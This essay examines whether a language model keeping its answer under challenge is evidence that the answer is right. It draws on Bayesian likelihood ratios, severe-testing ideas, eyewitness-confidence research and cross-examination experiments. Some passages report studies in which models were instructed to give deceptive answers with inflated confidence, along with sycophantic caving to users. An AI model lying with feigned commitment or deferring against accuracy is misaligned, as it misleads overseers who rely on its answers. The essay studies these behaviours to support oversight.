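# Should human overseers treat a model's persistence under challenge as evidence it is right?

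## What persistence can show, and how to measure it

A large language model's wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. A person who doubts an answer will often ask, "Are you sure?" If the model repeats the answer, perhaps with a little more explanation, many people would take that as a modest reason to believe it. Sometimes it is, but how good a reason depends on what the model would have done if its answer had been wrong, and the person usually doesn't know that.

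An *overseer* is a person who must decide whether to accept a model's answer, or its account of itself. *Persistence* means that the model keeps the same answer after a challenge. A *bare challenge* gives no reason and no rival answer. The standard example is "Are you sure?", and *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tried both this and the blunter "You are wrong!". An *informed challenge* supplies a rival answer, an argument or evidence.

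People question models in both ways. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 368,644 real exchanges in which a user had replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them the user either asked for grounds or confirmation, or disputed the answer. (Their dividing line is slightly different from the one here. They count a flat "that's wrong" as a dispute, although it gives the model nothing new to work with.)

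### Why the overseer needs a cue

A model's reaction to a challenge matters because overseers often can't look up the answer, or would take too long to do so. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, who describe it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) emphasizes efficiency, since even a check that is possible in principle may require more human judgment than is available.

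Ordinary users face an everyday version of the same problem. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, a word search that overcounts somewhat found appeals to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of the answers. Only 1.33% contained a web address. Even when a model gives a full argument, the user may be unable to judge it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) start from a user who receives an argument they could not have produced, and point out that reading it does not by itself settle whether to accept the claim.

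So the overseer falls back on a *diagnostic cue*, an observable sign that occurs at different rates with right and wrong answers. Persistence is one candidate, and stated confidence is another. Researchers often judge stated confidence by its *calibration*, how closely it matches the share of answers that are right. But confidence can be well calibrated and still be a poor cue. If a model says it is 70% sure of every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the overseer pick out the wrong answers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) makes this point about the usual measure of calibration error. Persistence should likewise be judged by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

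### Mistakes and lies

An overseer who asks "Are you sure?" may be worried that the model is mistaken or that it is lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by what the model believes. A model is inaccurate when its belief is false. It lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending the receiver to take the statement as true. A model can therefore be honest but wrong, or hold accurate beliefs and still lie to the user.

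Overseers should read persistence differently depending on whether they are worried about mistakes or lies. If a model has made an arithmetic slip, a challenge may prompt it to try again, and the second attempt may expose the slip. A lying model already disbelieves its statement, so a second attempt has no slip to expose. Whether it persists depends on whatever led it to lie, such as an instruction or a goal that the truth would obstruct.

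Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, measured something close to this. They had models rate each of their own answers from 0 to 1 for *belief* (how likely the answer is to be correct) and for *commitment* (how firmly the model could defend it if challenged). When they told one model, Qwen3-32B, to give false answers that appeared honest, its deceptive answers averaged 0.07 for belief and 0.44 for commitment. When they also told it to report the highest confidence it could justify, commitment rose to 0.85 while belief fell to 0.05. In scenarios where nobody had asked the model for falsehoods, low belief identified its deceptive answers with a score of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for low commitment, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

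Commitment thus gave some signal of deception, though a weaker one than belief did. These are also self-ratings, and Asad and colleagues did not establish that a model with high commitment would maintain its position in an actual argument.

Persistence indicates fairly directly what a model "believes", in a thin sense of the word. Ren and colleagues use it that way. They ask the model the same question three times with no pressure to lie, and if the answers disagree, they record that it has no belief. But a steady belief can be false. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind inside Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. An internal signal that was only a weak indicator of truth rose when the model kept a wrong answer, rose when it switched to the correct one, and fell when a user talked it out of a correct answer. The signal followed whichever answer the model currently held. On questions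 not used to fit the signal, the pattern held in that model and in Llama-3-8B but did not hold in three others.

The distinction between lies and mistakes matters most for an *interrogation-style evaluation*, which judges a model by its replies to repeated or adversarial questioning. To catch lies, evaluators need to know how often honest models and lying models stick to their answers. To catch mistakes, they need to know how often models stick to right answers and to wrong ones, and they can't substitute one set of rates for the other. The arithmetic is the same for both, and the remaining calculations here concern mistakes.

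### From Bayes' rule to the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is right, given that it persisted:

P(right | persists) = P(persists | right) × P(right) / P(persists)

The same rule gives the probability that it is wrong, with "wrong" in place of "right". Divide the first equation by the second and P(persists) cancels:

P(right | persists) / P(wrong | persists) = [P(persists | right) / P(persists | wrong)] × [P(right) / P(wrong)]

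The left side is the odds that a persisting answer is right. The last bracket is the odds before any challenge, which come from the *base rate*, the share of answers that were right to begin with. The middle bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, the share of right answers that persist divided by the share of wrong answers that persist. Persistence changes the odds only through this ratio, so the overseer learns nothing from persistence when the ratio is 1.

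Eyewitness research uses the same equation. Wixted and Mickes (2018), in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, apply it to police lineups. There, the event is a witness picking out the suspect, and the ratio compares how often this happens to guilty suspects and to innocent ones. Eyewitness researchers call it the diagnosticity ratio.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, so the odds before any challenge are 70 to 30. An overseer challenges all of them. In the first case, the model abandons 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, leaving 63 right and 18 wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, and 78% of the persisting answers are right, up from 70% before the challenge. This gain is perhaps smaller than the feeling of reassurance would suggest. The rates are invented but not outlandish. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues,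 2026), seven models that were merely asked to double-check changed between 0 and 21% of their right answers and between 3 and 40% of their wrong ones.

In the second case, the model keeps all 100 answers when challenged, so the ratio is 1 and the chance that a persisting answer is right stays at 70%. A model that never reconsiders cannot recover from its own mistakes, as Lee (2026) observes in *Room to Reconsider*, even if its steadiness looks admirable.

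A ratio of 1 can also come from the opposite behavior, *sycophancy*, which is a model's tendency to agree with or defer to the user at the expense of accuracy. If any challenge makes a sycophantic model abandon 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, seven right answers and three wrong ones persist, so 70% of the persisting answers are again right.

The chance that a persistent answer is right depends heavily on the base rate of correct answers. If the ratio is 1.5, as in the first case, but only 30 in 100 answers on a hard subject are right, persistence raises the chance that an answer is right from 30% to 39%, so it is still more likely wrong than right. The relevant base rate is the one for answers the overseer actually challenges, which may be lower than the model's published accuracy if the overseer mainly challenges answers that look doubtful.

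### Counting what persists

To estimate the ratio, someone has to ask the model questions with known answers, challenge each reply and count the outcomes. Two common measures are the *cave rate*, the share of right answers that the model replaces with wrong ones after a challenge, and the *correction rate*, the share of wrong answers that it replaces with right ones.

The cave rate and the correction rate do not quite determine the likelihood ratio. Setting refusals aside, a right answer can only change to a wrong one, so the share of right answers that persist is 1 minus the cave rate. But a wrong answer can change to a different wrong answer, which is neither persistence nor correction, and on four-option questions this can happen often. An experimenter who reports only the two rates therefore leaves out the share of wrong answers that persist, which the overseer needs. On true-or-false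 questions the two rates are enough, because a wrong answer can only change to the right one.

A measure of persistence also has to define what counts as keeping an answer, because a reply may open with an apology and end with the original answer. In Lee's experiments, one small model, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its replies to one set of questions with a concession but gave up only about a fifth of its right answers. Scoring the tone of those replies would have greatly overstated how often it gave up right answers. Basta and colleagues record hedges, partial agreement, refusals and drift to a third answer separately from outright concession.

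Recording only whether a model keeps its answer also misses changes in how strongly it supports that answer. A model can keep two answers under challenge but come close to abandoning one of them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses bare challenges such as "Can you think it over one more time?" and measures how much the model's support for its initial answer fluctuates from round to round, whether or not the answer flips.

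### A strong cue in a poor test

The third challenge is harsh and makes the model abandon 60% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. On average, 28 right answers and 1.5 wrong ones remain. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.05, which is 8, and about 95% of the remaining answers are right. Judged by the ratio, this is by far the best of the three challenges.

An overseer could act on persistence by accepting every answer the model keeps under challenge and rejecting every answer it doesn't. A verdict is correct when the overseer accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

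| | Case 1 (mild) | Case 2 (no effect) | Case 3 (harsh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that persist, of 70 | 63 | 70 | 28 |
| Wrong answers that persist, of 30 | 18 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 1 | 8 |
| Share of persisting answers that are right | 78% | 70% | 95% |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 75 | 70 | 56.5 |

In case 1, the overseer accepts 63 right answers and rejects 12 wrong ones, for 75 correct verdicts. An overseer who accepted every answer without a challenge would get 70. The harsh challenge in case 3 makes persistence the strongest cue but leads to the worst decisions, with 28 right answers accepted and 28.5 wrong ones rejected, for 56.5 correct verdicts.

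The trouble lies in the answers that fell. Of the 70.5 that the harsh challenge dislodged, 42 were right, about 60%. An overseer who throws them out is wrong more often than not. Trusting only what persists beats trusting everything when the challenge dislodges more wrong answers than right ones, counted in answers and not in percentages: 12 against 7 in case 1, 28.5 against 42 in case 3. (Lee derives a related break-even rule for whether a challenge raises the model's own accuracy.)

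Eyewitness researchers have argued over the same problem for years. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, object that the diagnosticity ratio mixes up how well witnesses can tell guilty suspects from innocent ones with how willing they are to pick anyone. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* notes that the ratio rises as witnesses become more reluctant to choose.

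Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, shows how this carries over to models. Suppose each answer has some amount of resistance to challenge, that right answers have more of it on average, and that the two groups form bell curves of equal width. A challenge sets a bar, and answers above it persist. The rates in case 1 put the centres of the curves about one standard deviation apart. If the curves stay in place and the bar rises until only 40% of right answers clear it, 10% of wrong answers still do, and the likelihood ratio rises from 1.5 to 4. The ratio rises only because the overseer pushed harder, since the model's right and wrong answers are no easier to tell apart. In case 3, where the ratio is 8, the curves are somewhat further apart (about 1.4 standard deviations), but the harsher challenge accounts for much of the difference from case 1.

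An evaluation can distinguish a model that resists every correction from one that resists only bad ones by using challenges of several strengths and plotting, for each strength, the share of right answers that persist against the share of wrong answers that persist. The area under the resulting curve measures how well persistence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how harsh any single challenge is. Wixted and Mickes recommend this measure for choosing between police lineup procedures. Basta and colleagues use the bell-curve version and count concessions, because a low concession rate alone is consistent with either kind of model.

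How harsh a challenge should be depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of mistake is, as Rotello and Chen point out for witnesses. Counting correct verdicts treats accepting a wrong answer and discarding a right one as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.1 times as bad, case 3 becomes better than case 1, and past about 19 times, the overseer would do best to accept nothing. An engineer who signs off on a dosage calculation may well want the harsh challenge. The overseer can also send answers that don't survive the challenge for a proper check instead of discarding them, but that means checking about 70 answers after the harsh challenge and 19 after the mild one.

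### Severe tests

An overseer would like a challenge to be what the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls a *severe test*. In *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), a claim passes a severe test when the data agree with it and it very probably would not have passed so well had it been false. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) gives the weakest form of this requirement, under which agreement is no evidence for a claim if the test would very probably have produced equally good agreement even if the claim were false.

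Here, the claim being tested is that the answer is correct. In case 2, a wrong answer had no chance of failing, so survival is no evidence of correctness, however firmly the model restates the answer. In case 1, a wrong answer had a 40% chance of failing. That is a test, but not a severe one, because most wrong answers survive it. In case 3, the chance was 95%, so survival is good evidence for the few answers that remain.

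The harsh challenge gives an overseer weaker grounds for rejecting an answer when the model retreats than for accepting one when it persists. Mayo notes that her idea also covers rejecting a claim, if one swaps in the opposite claim. By that standard, a retreat is good evidence that the answer was wrong only if a right answer would probably have stood firm. In case 3 only 40% of right answers do, so although persistence there passes a severe test of being right, retreat passes no severe test of being wrong.

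If "right" and "wrong" cover all the possibilities, a large likelihood ratio guarantees some severity. A ratio of 8, for example, requires that at least seven in eight wrong answers fail the test. Mayo objects that tests based only on such ratios, which statisticians call Bayes factors, can go wrong in two ways, and overseers are exposed to both.

Persistence can mislead when the comparison includes too few rival answers. Mayo gives the example of someone who sees a single white swan and weighs "90% of swans are white" against "all swans are black". The sighting favours the first claim infinitely over the second, yet it hardly tests the first claim, because it is also consistent with every other percentage above zero. Similarly, if an overseer suggests option B on a four-option question and the model stays with option A, the model may have had good grounds to reject B even though the right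 answer was C.

The other is selection. Suppose the overseer runs the challenge from case 1 three times, each in a fresh conversation, and reports that the answer "held up" if it did so at least once. If the runs are independent, 99.9% of right answers and 93.6% of wrong ones will meet that standard, and the likelihood ratio drops from 1.5 to about 1.07. The transcript of a successful run looks the same as before, but the ratio has to describe the procedure the overseer actually followed.

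Requiring the answer to hold all three times instead raises the ratio to about 3.4, but it would also reject 19 of the 70 right answers. As Zhang and colleagues note, every extra check guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. The higher ratio also depends on the three challenges being independent, which is a generous assumption. If the 18 wrong answers that survived the first challenge reflect firm misconceptions, they will survive the second and third as well, and repeating the challenge will not test them any further.

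Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. Their example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has n requirements, and the organiser picks one at random and compares it with fixed records. The chance of catching a faulty schedule is then at least 1 in n, and nothing the model writes can lower that minimum. Simply asking "Are you sure?" has no guaranteed minimum, because its chance of exposing a wrong answer depends on the model, the subject and the wording. An overseer can learn that chance only from someone who has tried the same challenge on questions with known answers.

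## Eyewitness confidence and accuracy in laboratory and police studies

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether confident witnesses are more likely to be right, mostly with witnesses who pick someone out of a police lineup. They usually measure how confident witnesses say they are, which is not the same as persistence under challenge. But they have also studied how confidence changes after the first answer, and found that initial and later confidence deserve very different amounts of trust.

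In a typical American photo lineup, the witness sees one suspect, who may or may not be guilty, and five *fillers*, people the police know to be innocent. The witness can pick the suspect, a filler or nobody. In a fair lineup, a witness who picks at random will pick a filler five times in six, and each time the police will know the witness is wrong.

In laboratory studies, researchers stage a crime or show a film of one. Some participants then see a lineup that includes the culprit, and others see one in which a similar face has replaced the culprit's. Participants who pick someone say how confident they are, and the researchers know whether each pick is correct.

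### What the correlation hid

For decades, researchers summarized the relationship between confidence and accuracy with a correlation coefficient, scoring each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Early studies mostly found values between 0 and 0.2. A 1995 review by Sporer, Penrod, Read and Cutler found a correlation of 0.41 for witnesses who picked someone, but courts continued to hear that the link was weak. Georgia's Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they may consider a witness's certainty.

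Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed in 1996 that the correlation between confidence and accuracy can be low even when confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of the witnesses say they are 60% sure and half say 80%, and each group is right exactly that often. The correlation is only 0.22. If half say 10% and half say 90%, still perfectly calibrated, it is 0.8. The witnesses' statements of confidence are equally trustworthy in both cases and differ only in their spread. The correlation measures how well confidence separates accurate from inaccurate witnesses across a whole group, but a juror with one witness wants to know how often witnesses with that level of confidence are right.

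A calibration curve plots the share of right answers at each level of confidence, so a juror can use it more directly than a correlation to judge how likely a witness is to be right. In an experiment Brewer and Wells published in 2006, witnesses who were 0 to 20% confident in their pick were right 26.6% of the time, and those who were 90 to 100% confident were right 84.9% of the time. In the same data, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.32 for one of the two people witnesses had to identify and 0.36 for the other.

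Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, go a step further and leave out the filler picks, since nobody prosecutes a filler. For each level of confidence they calculate:

accuracy of suspect picks = guilty suspects picked / (guilty suspects picked + innocent suspects picked)

In one of their examples, witnesses viewing eight-person lineups make 80 confident picks of the culprit and 80 confident picks from lineups without the culprit, so half of the picks are right. In a fair lineup, only an eighth of the wrong picks, or 10, would fall on the innocent suspect. If only picks of suspects are counted, 80 of 90, or 89%, are right. Accuracy rises because the other 70 wrong picks fall on fillers, who are known to be innocent, and not because the witnesses remember better.

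### Confidence under good conditions

Wixted and Wells recalculated the results of 15 experiments that had used a 100-point confidence scale. Witnesses who picked the suspect with 0 to 20% confidence were right 63.7% of the time on average, where chance was about 50%. At 90 to 100% confidence, the average was 97.1%, and no experiment fell below 94%. With the culprit in half of the lineups, those averages correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.8 for a low-confidence pick and 33 for a high-confidence one. Three of the older experiments, whose correlations between confidence and accuracy averaged only 0.37, showed much the same pattern when Wixted and Wells replotted them.

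These figures apply to what Wixted and Wells call *pristine* conditions, of which there are five:

1. The lineup has only one suspect. If everyone in it is a suspect, a witness who guesses can't fail, and any guess may send someone to trial.
2. The suspect doesn't stand out. If the witness described a man with a moustache and only the suspect has one, the fillers give no protection.
3. The officer warns the witness that the offender may not be there. Witnesses tend to assume that their job is to find someone, and "none of these" may be the right answer.
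4. The officer running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is, and so can't steer the witness. Garrioch and Brimacombe led some lineup administrators to believe that the culprit was in a particular position. Witnesses who chose that position were much more confident than witnesses whose administrators had no such belief, although every administrator denied having given any feedback.
5. The officer records the witness's confidence at the time of the pick, before anything else can change it.

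Confident identifications are much less accurate when the suspect stands out in the lineup. In an experiment by Colloff, Wade and Strange, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the lineup had that feature, confident picks were right about 66% of the time, compared with about 86% in fair lineups. Even 86% is well below the usual figure of about 95%, and Wixted and Wells have no explanation for the difference. In another experiment, the innocent suspect was a lightly altered photograph of the culprit, and confident picks were right only about 70% of the time.

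Wixted and Wells argue that a hesitant first identification is error-prone however the police ran the lineup. Flaws in the procedure don't make a hesitant identification more reliable, but a suggestive procedure can make a witness with a weak memory feel confident. High confidence is therefore strong evidence of accuracy only if the procedure was sound.

The base rate also matters, as it does with persistence. In one set of fair lineups, if only 35% of lineups contained the culprit, confident picks would still be about 90% right, but hesitant picks would be 63% right. Accuracy among the cases that reach trial can also differ from accuracy at the lineup. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 confident identifications, of which 2% are wrong. If all 200 innocent suspects go to trial and 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty, only 294 guilty suspects are tried. About 40% of the defendants on trial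 are then innocent, even though 98% of the original identifications were right. Under other plausible assumptions, 96% of the identifications that reach trial are right, so the example illustrates a risk but doesn't estimate its size.

### Real robberies in Houston

Witnesses in laboratory studies have not experienced a real crime, and little depends on their answers. In 2013, the Robbery Division of the Houston Police Department tested real witnesses under controlled conditions. Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016) analyzed 348 photo lineups from this test in *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups*. In each lineup, the suspect was a stranger to the witness, and the officer in charge didn't know which photo showed the suspect. Witnesses who picked someone rated their confidence as high, medium or low. They picked the suspect in 114 lineups and a filler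 in 104. In the other 130, the witness picked nobody.

No one knows for certain which of the 114 suspects were guilty, so the researchers used the fillers to estimate how many picks were wrong. A witness who guesses in a fair six-person lineup is five times as likely to pick a filler as the suspect, so the 104 filler picks imply about 21 guesses that landed on a suspect. Some of those guesses will have landed on a guilty suspect. In the researchers' simplest model, which assumes that half of the lineups contained the culprit, about 14 of the 21 landed on innocent suspects. That leaves about 100 right picks out of 114, or 88%.

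The same calculation gives 97% at high confidence, 87% at medium and 64% at low, close to the laboratory results. The raw counts fit this pattern, since confident witnesses picked 72 suspects and only 17 fillers, although there were five times as many fillers as suspects.

The assumption that half of the lineups contained the culprit may well be wrong, so Wixted and colleagues also used a signal detection model, which can estimate that share from the data. They first tested the model on an experiment with 908 participants, leaving out the information about which lineups contained the culprit, and it recovered the true accuracy at each level of confidence. For Houston, the model estimated that 35% of lineups contained the culprit and that confident picks were still highly accurate.

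Both models assume that an innocent suspect attracts no more picks than any one filler. To check this, the researchers gave 49 people the suspects' descriptions and asked them to find the suspects in 30 of the lineups. These people picked the suspect 18% of the time, about what chance would give, which supports the assumption. But the check can't detect a resemblance that the description left out. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault after police made him a suspect because he resembled a sketch of the attacker. In such a case, each filler who matches only the verbal description will draw fewer mistaken picks than the innocent suspect, and the estimated accuracy will be too high.

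A smaller study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, found a similar pattern. Witnesses viewing lineups of strangers chose the suspect in 25 of the 26 picks they made rapidly and with absolute certainty, and in about 60% of their less certain picks.

### How "I think" became "I'm sure"

In 1984, a man broke into college student Jennifer Thompson's apartment and raped her at knifepoint. Thomas (2016), in *Police Lineups*, recounts that she tried to memorize his face during the attack so that she could testify against him. The police then showed her a set of photographs. Everyone in it was a suspect, so there were no fillers, people known to be innocent, whose selection would have revealed a mistake. She hesitated for nearly five minutes before choosing Ronald Cotton and saying, "I think this is the guy."

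Thompson's confidence grew after the police gave her encouraging feedback. They also held a live lineup that included Cotton. At the 1985 trial she confidently identified him, and the court convicted him largely on her testimony. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. The real attacker, Bobby Poole, had been in neither lineup. In 2000, Thompson wrote in *The New York Times* that she had been "completely confident" when she first saw Cotton's photograph.

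Thompson would have seemed an excellent witness to a juror who judged witnesses by their persistence. The useful evidence was her hesitation at the start, but by the trial she no longer showed it or remembered it.

Cases like Cotton's can't show how strongly a witness's persistence in court indicates, in general, that the witness is right. The witness was wrong in all of them, and a witness who had backed down before the trial would probably not have helped to convict anyone. To find out what changes a witness's confidence, researchers need to run experiments that control what the witness hears.

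### Feedback and repeated tests

Wells and Bradfield ran the best-known experiments on feedback to eyewitnesses in 1998. Some participants who had picked the wrong person heard a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect," while others heard nothing. Steblay, Wells and Douglass pooled the later research in a 2014 meta-analysis, *The Eyewitness Post-Identification Feedback Effect 15 Years Later*. According to Wixted and Wells, it found that confirming feedback raised confidence in mistaken identifications by about one standard deviation. If confidence follows a bell curve, a typical mistaken witness who received this feedback would be more confident than about 84% of the mistaken witnesses who heard nothing.

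Feedback has less effect on the confidence of witnesses who are right, presumably because many of them are already confident. It therefore narrows the confidence gap between right and wrong witnesses, which makes confidence a poorer cue to accuracy.

An investigator also cannot recover witnesses' original confidence by asking them later how sure they were. In the feedback experiments, witnesses who had heard the remark remembered having been more confident from the start. *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses*, an earlier meta-analysis (Douglass and Steblay, 2006), found large effects on remembered certainty and on how good a view witnesses thought they had had. When Wells and Bradfield asked witnesses whether the remark had influenced them, the reports of those who said no had shifted as much as the reports of those who said yes.

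Witnesses can also become more confident without any feedback. Preparing for cross-examination raises their confidence, apparently because rehearsing an event makes the memory more vivid. Seeing the suspect again has a similar effect, which is the main argument for testing a witness's memory of a face only once. After the first lineup, the suspect's face is familiar partly because the witness saw it there. If the witness attributes that familiarity to the crime, they will be more confident in a second identification than in the first, even though the second is less reliable.

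Wixted and Wells explain this with the bell curves of signal detection theory. In their illustration, 37% of guilty suspects and 2% of innocent ones seem familiar enough for a confident identification, a likelihood ratio of 18.5. If seeing the faces again made all of them more familiar, by one standard deviation of the innocent group's curve, while the witness's standard for saying "I'm sure" stayed the same, about 15% of innocent suspects would pass it. Even if every guilty suspect passed too, the ratio could be no higher than about 7, so confident identifications would be more common but weaker evidence of guilt.

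### The dispute over confident first identifications

Researchers on both sides agree that a witness's confidence in the courtroom is a poor guide to accuracy and that hesitation in a first identification is a sign of possible error. They disagree about how far to trust a confident first identification made outside the laboratory.

In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) dispute Wixted and Wells's claim that mistaken witnesses in the DNA exoneration cases were usually unsure at first. Wixted and Wells cite Garrett's own study, for which he obtained trial records for 161 exonerations that involved mistaken witnesses. In 34 of them (21%), witnesses testified that they had been uncertain at first. Adding the cases in which a witness first picked someone else or nobody, or had never seen the attacker's face, brings the total to 91, or 57%. For the rest, the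 records don't show how sure the witness was. Only four of the 161 cases had a full recording of the identification, so most of the evidence is trial testimony about witnesses' earlier confidence, which the feedback experiments give good reason to distrust.

This objection does not affect the laboratory results. But it removes a reason to think confident first mistakes are rare in real cases, because nobody has the records needed to count them.

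Berkowitz and colleagues also point out that the first lineup may not be the first test of a witness's memory. The witness may already have seen the suspect's face in a newspaper or on Facebook, and if that contaminated the memory, recording confidence at the lineup is too late. Berkowitz and colleagues examined 703 exonerations involving mistaken witnesses, and in 321 of them (46%), the innocent person had first become a suspect because of an eyewitness's memory.

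Some witnesses are also poor judges of their own memories. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research in which people who were bad at recognizing faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. Police can't tell from a witness's stated confidence alone whether the witness is one of these people.

Wixted and Wells find that confident witnesses who saw the culprit only briefly, or long ago, are often as accurate as confident witnesses who had better conditions. In experiments by Palmer, Brewer, Weber and Nagesh, people who saw a face for 5 seconds remembered it worse than people who saw it for 90 seconds and made fewer confident picks, but those picks were just as accurate. The same held for a week's delay and, in other studies, for the presence of a weapon. Distance may be an exception. In a 2014 study by Lampinen and colleagues, the accuracy of confident answers fell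 to roughly 70% at the longest distances, although participants judged faces one at a time and not in a lineup. Wixted and Wells say it is too early for a firm conclusion.

Several commentaries accompanied the 2017 review. In one, *If I'm Certain, Is It True?*, Loftus and Greenspan (2017) noted how surprising it was that Wixted and Wells were writing together after years of public disagreement. Loftus and Greenspan call the findings important in *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the exchange. The summary also raises the question of what anyone can conclude in the many cases where conditions are not pristine.

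In *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) reply that confidence can remain useful in those cases. They note that even in unfair lineups, confident witnesses were right more often than hesitant ones, although the most confident were less accurate than in fair lineups. Some departures from the five conditions may do little harm. In one experiment, 93% of suspect identifications were correct whether or not witnesses were warned that the culprit might be absent. In another, an administrator steered witnesses towards the suspect, and those who picked an innocent suspect as a result were less confident than usual, so confidence was still some guide to accuracy.

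This reply is persuasive about the ranking of witnesses, but a court also needs to know how often the confident ones are wrong. If a badly built lineup can raise that figure from 3% to 30%, a juror who doesn't know how the police built the lineup can't safely rely on the 97% accuracy figure.

### From witnesses to models

This research supports relying on confidence recorded at the first test, before any challenge, but it doesn't support relying on steadfastness a witness shows later. The lineup studies did not ask witnesses "Are you sure?" and count who stood firm. The closest equivalent is a witness repeating an identification in court, and both sides warn jurors against relying on that. Researchers have studied hostile questioning of witnesses in separate experiments.

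An overseer can borrow some of the lineup procedure. The model's first answer, with any confidence it states before the overseer reacts, is equivalent to a witness's first identification. The question should be neutral, because an overseer who hints at the expected answer can steer the model, as an officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect can steer a witness. Once the overseer has said "That looks right to me," any further confidence the model states may only reflect that approval.

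The rule about testing a witness only once needs changing for language models. Each test alters a witness's memory, but ordinary use of a model doesn't change its weights (the numbers it learned in training). An overseer can therefore open a new conversation and ask again with no trace of the first answer, as long as the product doesn't carry memories between conversations. Asking again in the same conversation is more like showing a witness the same suspect again, because the first answer remains in the text the model works from. New conversations avoid that problem, although a firm misconception can still turn up in all of them.

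The accuracy percentages for witnesses don't apply to models. Wixted and Wells suggest that people learn from daily life that a strong feeling of recognition is usually right. Nobody trains witnesses to please jurors, but developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, so a model's assured tone may partly reflect what raters liked. Much of the 97% accuracy of confident witnesses is also due to the lineup's fillers, people known to be innocent, because a mistaken witness often picks one of them instead of the suspect. A model's answers have no such safeguard, so an overseer who accepts the confident ones accepts all the wrong ones among them.

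Even the link between low confidence and error in eyewitnesses depends on how human memory works, so evaluators need to test whether it holds for each model, using the model's stated confidence before any challenge.

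## Cross-examination experiments with witnesses and suspects

A lineup study ends once the witness has picked someone and said how sure they are, but at a trial the other side's lawyer then challenges the witness. Courts have long trusted this cross-examination to bring out the truth. John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of the law of evidence, called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". According to the law professor Jules Epstein, judges at all levels still treat it as a sufficient test of many kinds of evidence.

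If Wigmore was right, mistaken witnesses should give way under questioning and accurate ones should hold firm. *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reports that many lawyers believe cross-examination poses no problem for a truthful witness. Researchers can test both predictions with staged events, as in the lineup studies.

Cross-examination is mostly a series of informed challenges, since the lawyer usually suggests a rival answer. But the lawyer is trying to weaken the testimony, whether or not it is true. Legal textbooks advise against open questions, which let the witness say something damaging, and recommend jumping between topics so the witness can't see where the questions are heading.

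### A trainee barrister and 22 students

In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some watched in pairs and discussed it afterwards, not knowing that their partner had seen a slightly different version. These students gave less accurate accounts than those who had watched alone. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined all the students. The researchers had told the barrister that a fictitious client would benefit if the students changed their accounts on four critical points.

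Sixteen of the 22 witnesses (73%) changed at least one of the four answers. Three changed three answers, and nobody changed all four. Between 22 and 35 of the 88 critical answers (25 to 40%) therefore changed, so most stayed the same. Accuracy still fell by 26%, because witnesses gave up right answers as well as wrong ones. After cross-examination, witnesses who had watched alone were no more accurate than those whose partners had misled them.

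Every witness in this experiment went through cross-examination, so some of the loss may be ordinary forgetting over four weeks.

### Children who changed their answers

In 2003, Zajac and Hayne ran a larger test with children, which they describe in a review with O'Neill. They took 5- and 6-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children what they remembered, then asked four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of the interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. The script drew on real trials and included confusing questions and reasons to disbelieve the child, such as the suggestion that someone had told the child what to say.

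Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and a third changed all four. They were as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one, so standing firm was no evidence of accuracy (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Their final accuracy was no better than chance, even among children who had answered every question correctly the first time.

Zajac and Hayne (2006), in *The negative effect of cross-examination style questioning on children's accuracy*, repeated the test with 9- and 10-year-olds. These children changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so their persistence was some evidence that an answer was right. But they also gave up 43% of their right answers, and their accuracy fell. When initial accuracy is high, losing right answers at that rate outweighs any possible gain from corrections. If 80 of 100 answers are right at first, a child loses about 34 of them and has only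 20 wrong ones to correct.

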